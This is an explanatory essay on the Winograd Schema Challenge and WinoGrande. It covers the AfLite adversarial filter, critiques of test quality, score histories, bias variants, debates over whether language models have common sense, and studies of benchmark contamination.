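Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, asked in *WINOGRANDE* whether models scoring around 90% had acquired common sense or had found patterns that the test's writers had put in by accident. They pointed out that even experts repeat themselves without noticing, and that about 13.5% of WSC273 could be answered by word association. To address this, they collected a great many problems and filtered them by machine.

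For WinoGrande, crowdworkers earned 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences they wrote. Workers starting from nothing tend to repeat the same kind of sentence, so each one received a random article from the how-to site WikiHow and had to use a word from it. Sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long, and twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender, and others about two objects. The workers wrote about 77,000 sentences.

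Three other workers then checked each sentence. A sentence passed if most of them chose the intended answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly better, and if they could not work out the answer from only the few words around the pronoun. About 53,000 sentences, or 68%, passed. The published problems have a blank in place of the pronoun.

The last step was AfLite, an adversarial filter, which removes test items that a simple classifier can answer from surface patterns. It works as follows:

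1. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems, which they then threw away. They used this model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence.
2. They trained 64 linear classifiers to predict the right option from the embeddings alone. A linear classifier only weighs the numbers and adds them up, so it cannot do anything resembling reasoning. Each one learned from a different random set of 10,000 problems and then predicted the answers to all the others.
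3. For each problem, they calculated what share of these predictions was right. In the first round a typical problem would get about 50 predictions. If 40 were right, its score would be 0.8.
4. They removed the 500 highest-scoring problems, provided that these scored at least 0.75, and went back to the second step with what remained. They stopped when a round had fewer than 500 problems to remove.

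This left 12,282 problems, of which 1,767 form the test set. The team also released most of the rejected problems as extra training material, which brings WinoGrande's total to 43,972.

In one rejected pair, William climbs only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. A solver can match the negative word to the person described less favourably without knowing anything about climbing. In a pair that was kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, which leaves one of them less time to get ready for school. Matching doesn't work here because neither boy comes across as better than the other.

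Sakaguchi and colleagues checked the filter by comparing the embeddings of problems whose answer was the first option with those of problems whose answer was the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 2.53 before filtering to 0.12 afterwards. Removing the same number of problems at random barely changed it.

People scored 94.0% on the filtered test, by majority vote of three workers. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 79.1% after training on the unfiltered set of 40,938 problems, but only 50%, which is chance, when given just the words from immediately before the blank onwards. When it was trained on only the 9,248 filtered problems, its score on the full sentences also fell to chance, whereas training on about 10,000 problems from the unfiltered set gave 74.7%.

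That contrast casts doubt on the idea that the filter removes shortcuts and keeps common sense. If the rejected problems taught only shortcuts, and the test no longer contained those shortcuts, training on the rejected problems should not have helped. Either some shortcuts survived in the test, or the filter also removed problems that carry real knowledge. AfLite removes problems whose answers are easy to predict from RoBERTa's embeddings, but it cannot check why they are easy to predict.

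### Scores up to 2021

Training on WinoGrande also improved scores on the older tests. RoBERTa scored 83.1% on WSC273 after fine-tuning on the undergraduates' sentences and 90.1% after fine-tuning on WinoGrande. Its score on COPA, which does not test pronoun resolution, rose from 86.4% to 90.6%. Sakaguchi and colleagues left open whether the model had learned transferable knowledge or the tests all shared the same accidental patterns.

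The table gives scores as percentages and shows how quickly they changed. Most of the figures come from Kocijan and colleagues' 2022 history of the challenge. Trinh and Le's system put each candidate into the sentence and chose the version that its language models found more probable. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no fine-tuning on pronoun problems.

| Date | System | WSC273 | WNLI or SuperGLUE WSC | WinoGrande |
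|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le | 63.7 | | |
| 2018 | BERT team, constant answer | | 65.1 | |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7 | | |
| May 2019 | BERT with pronoun training | 72.5 | 74.7 | |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa, several models voting | | 89.0 | |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande | 90.1 | 85.6 | 79.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3 | | 77.7 |
| 2020 | T5 trained on WinoGrande | | | 84.6 |
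| 2021 | UNICORN | | | 91.3 |
| | People | 92.1 to 96.5 | 95.9 to 100 | 94.0 |

UNICORN was a version of T5 trained on WinoGrande and other commonsense tasks. Three of WinoGrande's four authors helped to build it, and it scored highly on their test less than two years after the test came out. They had half expected this, having argued in the original paper that no fixed test would last and that benchmarks would have to change along with the models.

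### The designers' complaint

The designers of the original challenge sympathised with WinoGrande's aim, and in 2021 Morgenstern introduced it in *Communications of the ACM* with a piece about its importance. But Kocijan and colleagues, including Morgenstern and Davis, found that many items in the filtered set broke the original rules. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the solver must say which had terrible nerves recently. "Nerves" tends to appear with "anxiety" in ordinary text, so the item is not Google-proof. Other items contained the answer outright or were hard for people to follow.

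AfLite judges each sentence separately and often removes one of a pair of twins. Sakaguchi and colleagues had reported that about a third of the filtered problems lacked a twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. For the unpaired problems, WinoGrande relies on the filter alone, and the filter can only catch patterns that showed up in the embeddings of one model from 2019.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), published before this complaint, defends AfLite more fully. It gives a theoretical justification and applies AfLite to several other language and image datasets, where the filter removed biases that nobody had identified beforehand. That supports filtering as a method, but a filter cannot improve a badly written sentence. The builders' best evidence of quality is the human score of 94%, which shows that most items have a clear answer. It doesn't show that finding the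 answer takes common sense, because people would also get the item about Justin and Robert right.

Smaller projects had the same quality problem. Nicos Isaak, who had entered the 2016 contest, and Loizos Michael built a crowdsourcing site that collected 165 candidate schemas. Kocijan and colleagues judged 84 of them valid. Isaak and Michael also wrote a program that drafts pronoun problems from Wikipedia sentences for people to correct. Editors produced ten problems in 20 minutes with the program and seven without it.

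### Other uses of the format

Some researchers used the schema to test for gender bias. WinoGender, from 2018, has 120 sentence templates, each with an occupation, another person and a form of "he", "she" or "they". In one, a surgeon operated on a child, and "his" or "her" tumour had grown. The tumour is the child's whichever pronoun appears, so a system that changes its answer with the pronoun is relying on a stereotype about surgeons. One older rule-based program resolved "she" correctly 38% of the time when most people in the occupation were women and 10% when most were men. For RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande, the gap was less than one percentage point.

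SuperGLUE includes WinoGender as a diagnostic, and Wang and colleagues warned against reading too much into a good score. BERT gave the same answer for both genders 97.8% of the time, but its answers were barely more accurate than guessing. They added that even an accurate system with a good score may be biased in ways the test doesn't cover.

Another group independently created WinoBias in the same year. It has 3,160 sentences about pairs of occupations, half of which fit gender stereotypes and half of which go against them. Publicly available programs scored up to 21 points lower on the sentences that go against stereotypes.

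Winoground (2022) applies the idea to images. A model gets two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and has to match each caption to its picture.

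## What high scores show about understanding

By 2021 language models scored about as well as people on the Winograd tests, but few researchers who had built or studied these tests concluded that the models had common sense. Some critics thought that faults in the tests had inflated the scores. The designers of the original challenge came to doubt that short questions of a single kind could establish common sense. On a more favourable reading, the models had learned much of the relevant knowledge from text, and the designers had been wrong to think that only humanlike reasoning could solve the schemas.

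### Faults in the tests

Annotators for *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) found 37 sentences in WSC273 that break the Google-proof rule. In one, a map will show a building because "it is very famous", and people call buildings famous far more often than maps. A mid-sized version of GPT-2 got 92% of the 37 right but only 66% of the rest.

Word association therefore helped GPT-2, but it cannot explain scores near 90%. A program that solved all 37 associative sentences and guessed on the others would average 57%. RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 89.7% on the whole set and 89.5% without the associative sentences.

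Trichelair and colleagues also found 131 sentences in which the two candidates can trade places. For example, if Emma sees that Janie is open but doesn't pass her the ball, swapping the names makes Janie the one who sees, so the right answer changes too. On the swapped sentences, the accuracy of Trinh and Le's best system fell from 63% to 53%, and GPT-2's fell from 68% to 62%. Trinh and Le's system should have changed its answer every time, but did so only 44% of the time. Trichelair and colleagues concluded that problems with the experimental setup explained most of the recent gains, though a small part was genuine progress.

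In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attributed the apparent progress to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge that models picked up from large training sets made for the task.

They made the scoring stricter by giving credit only when a model got both twins right. This generally lowers scores. Guessing falls from 50% to 25%, and a model that gets 70% of sentences right gets only 49% of pairs if its errors on the twins are unrelated. A lower score is therefore not in itself a sign of less understanding. RoBERTa's 89.7% became 79.4%, close to the 80% that unrelated errors would give. Paired scoring is most useful for catching a model that ignores the special word, because such a model gets no pairs right.

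To look for clues, Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had RoBERTa choose between the same two nouns. No person could do this reliably. RoBERTa got 40% of the WSC273 pairs and 31% of the WinoGrande pairs right, so both sets contain clues. But it got 79% and 58% on the full sentences, and the clues account for only part of those scores.

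Elazar and colleagues' boldest claim was that language models had almost no common sense before fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word, and had each model choose between the two special words. For the trophy schema, a model would have to complete "the trophy is too ___" with "large" or "small", then do the same for the suitcase. On WinoGrande, the best of six models, a relative of BERT called ALBERT, got 21% of pairs right, which they described as random performance.

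However, ALBERT also got 59% of the individual sentences right, and the two figures together imply that it was not guessing. It must have chosen the same word for both twins in about 76% of pairs, got both right in 21%, and got both wrong in only 3%. A guesser would get both wrong as often as both right. ALBERT usually preferred one of the words regardless of the noun, but when its answer did depend on the noun, it was right about six times out of seven. On WSC273 without the associative sentences, it got 55% of pairs right. The models evidently had some of the relevant knowledge before any fine-tuning, but could not use it reliably.

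Elazar and colleagues had a better argument against relying on fine-tuning. A training sentence about steel and wood may teach a model that steel is hard, but nothing about styrofoam. There are too many everyday facts to cover this way, so in their view a training set should teach only the format of the task. GPT-3 met that condition, since it was given a few dozen examples at most, and it scored 88% on WSC273. Elazar and colleagues called its results impressive but warned that its training text had included some of the schemas.

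### The designers' verdict

Kocijan and colleagues, who included Davis and Morgenstern, accepted that language models had beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge. They judged that it had met two of its three aims, to be easy for people and simple to mark, but had failed at the third, to test common sense.

Their first lesson was to be cautious with proxy tasks, narrow tasks used to stand in for a broader ability that is hard to measure. The designers had assumed that a system able to solve the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could even act intelligently in general. They now considered both assumptions false. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that such assumptions are riskier for machines because one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI systems.

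They also warned against assuming that a machine must do a task the way people do. The designers knew what knowledge they would use to work out who was ungrateful for a college education, and they had assumed that a program would need the same knowledge and have to reason with it.

Another lesson was that a test set should cover as much of its target as possible. Only one schema in the collection deals with what people think about other people's beliefs, none deals with sharing scarce resources, and hardly any involve farming or crafts such as knitting.

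Finally, a test that is easy to mark may not show much about understanding. The challenge's designers did not require explanations because they had no clear way to grade them. Kocijan and colleagues thought this might have hastened the challenge's defeat, but that if explanations had been required, their own paper would probably have been about the difficulty of grading them.

Trichelair and colleagues had complained that 273 sentences were too few. If ten programs guessed at random, the best would have a more than one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. Davis and his co-authors were less apologetic about the size of the set, and replied that the schemas were never meant for training programs or measuring small differences. A hundred sentences are more than enough to distinguish a program that scores 50% from people who score 95%.

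The reply works for the programs of 2011. By the end of 2019, though, researchers were comparing models that scored about 90% with people who scored 92% to 96%. On a test of 273 sentences, a score of 90% has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way. Kocijan and colleagues also conceded that a hundred or so schemas could not cover the many areas of common sense.

More sentences would not have satisfied them, because they doubted that any set of short questions of one simple type could be an adequate test. Developers can always build a similar training set and fine-tune a model on it. The model may then resolve pronouns as if it knew that small things fit into large containers, but fail to use this fact when it plans how to load a van, whereas a person who understands containers can do both.

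This is a strong argument against fine-tuned models like RoBERTa. It is weaker against a general-purpose model that answers the schemas after a few examples and handles many other tasks without further training. Such a model might still fail to apply facts about containers in other tasks, but researchers can test that directly. Kocijan and colleagues suggested such tests, including open-ended questions about a long document and new tasks to carry out from verbal instructions.

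### Learning common sense from text

*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) made the clearest claim that models had learned common sense. Its most successful scoring method compares the probability of "is too big" after "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy" with its probability after "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase". A model trained on enough text about things that don't fit should assign the phrase a higher probability after "the trophy". The model learns this knowledge as word probabilities, so nobody has to write it down as a rule.

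*Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), a critical commentary, interpreted them as claiming that their system did the kind of reasoning that understanding language requires. Such a claim was premature, since the system scored 64% and did little better than chance when the names were swapped. Later results fit their view better. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 after seeing only a few examples.

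The designers conceded part of this view, writing that it had been a mistake to assume that resolving pronouns requires commonsense knowledge and reasoning. But they saw little evidence that language models could consistently reason with common sense.

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun also thought that the designers had misjudged what the task required. In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), they argue that the challenge looked like a test of common sense only because of a view of language associated with symbolic AI, the tradition of writing knowledge down in formal languages. They say most researchers on language models reject that view, and that without it the schemas appear to test only linguistic competence. They conclude that no language-based test is likely to reveal much about common sense, which they think language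 models still seem to lack.

Their distinction is hard to apply to the trophy schema. The pronoun could grammatically refer to either noun in both sentences, so the competence needed to pick the right one must include some information about sizes and containers. Calling that competence linguistic does not show whether a model can use the same information to pack a suitcase. Their conclusion would also count against the designers' proposal to ask open-ended questions about long documents, since that test also relies on language.

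### Levesque's later view

Levesque did not co-write the designers' verdict, but by then he had moved away from the idea behind his test. He had argued in his 2017 book *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* that AI systems made strange mistakes because they lacked common sense. He and Brachman then worked out what common sense is, in the book *Machines like Us* (2022) and a shorter paper.

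*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge from experience effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals. Knowing many commonsense facts is not enough. Someone who can say whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear might do well in a trivia game, but people who tell somebody to use a little common sense want that person to act differently.

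They think that people use common sense mainly when a routine breaks down. A person can drive to work with little thought until something odd happens on the road. The driver then uses common sense to find a quick explanation or a next step, and turns to slower analysis only if that fails. A system with common sense must therefore detect that something is wrong, recall the right experience and give up at the right time.

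Brachman and Levesque complain that AI researchers have built "fact calculators", which draw conclusions from whatever facts a user gives them but have no goals of their own. Their criticism covers the logical tradition in which they made their names as well as newer systems built on deep learning. They ask what an appropriate test for common sense would be but never mention the Winograd schema.

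By their definition, it could not be one, because the tester chooses the question, the machine has no goal that depends on the answer, and nothing unexpected happens. Levesque and his co-authors set a much lower standard in 2012, when they counted resolving a pronoun from background knowledge as thinking.

Levesque's home page lists no book after 2022, and he does not appear to have said publicly whether the language models released since then have changed his mind.

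### Paraphrased and leaked sentences

If a model understands a sentence, it should also understand a paraphrase. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande's development set so that the blank came at the end of each sentence. They discarded 82 of the 1,267 problems as flawed. All ten models they tested, released between 2022 and 2024, did worse on the paraphrases. LLaMA 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78% to 70%, and the smallest LLaMA 2 model fell from 69% to 58%.

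But Gevers and colleagues changed the scoring method along with the wording. For the original sentences, they filled the blank with each option in turn and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed. In the reworded sentences, no words follow the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the two options themselves. This method may favour a name because it is common or short. Elazar and colleagues had criticised comparisons of this kind because models split some nouns into more pieces than others.

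The scoring method can change a model's score more than the paraphrasing did. Gevers and colleagues measured 66% for Gemma 2 27B on the original sentences, while its developers had reported 83.7%. The lower scores on the paraphrases may mean that the models' understanding is fragile, but establishing this would require testing both versions with the same scoring method.

Gevers and colleagues also looked for contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Contamination is a serious problem for the original schemas, which have been online since 2011. RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains 58% of them. Estimates for WinoGrande's development set are around 1%, and Gevers and colleagues found that memorisation had a minimal effect on the scores.

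In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for contamination in four newer base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). They gave each model some worked examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, with their options and correct answers.

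The table gives the models' ordinary scores on WinoGrande's development set and the share of its problems that they reproduced, both as percentages.

| Base model | Score | Problems reproduced with answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.0 | 12.7 |
| Hy3-preview | 82.2 | 12.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 83.7 | 13.8 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 87.2 | 14.4 |

Qin and colleagues do not count the WinoGrande matches as leaks, because a model that has seen one problem in a twin pair can write the other. In one problem, Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, so Maria gets the easier cases. To write the twin, the model only has to change "easier" to "harder" and the answer from Maria to Sarah. When the models wrote out a WinoGrande problem, they gave the right answer 80% to 86% of the time. That is close to their ordinary scores, and they would probably have scored higher if they had been reciting from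 memory.

These four scores are below the 94% that people got on the WinoGrande test set, but none of the four models was among the strongest of 2026. Flawed problems in the development set may also explain part of the gap.

### Longer tasks

In the final version of their paper, published in December 2023, Kocijan and colleagues wrote that common sense was still one of the major challenges facing AI. They pointed to nonsensical answers from language models and to robots with little grasp of their surroundings. Marcus and Davis repeated the claim in January 2025. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, they said that developers could fix any particular foolish mistake, but that new ones kept appearing because nobody had found a robust solution. They conceded that language models might have "knowledge of some form".

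Mistakes like these show that a system is unreliable, but not how often it fails or whether newer systems fail less. Mitchell argued in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, August 2026) that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, which cannot explain themselves either. She also recalls a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from the people around it. A program can similarly pick up cues that the writer of a schema left by accident.

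Developers have begun to test AI systems on much longer tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This is closer to what Brachman and Levesque had in mind than a pronoun question is, because the agent must take many steps to reach a practical goal. The rise also weakens the claim that language models can use what they know only on the narrow task that tests it. But the index does not measure common sense alone. An agent can fail a project because it handles design software badly, or succeed through technical skill on a job with few surprises.
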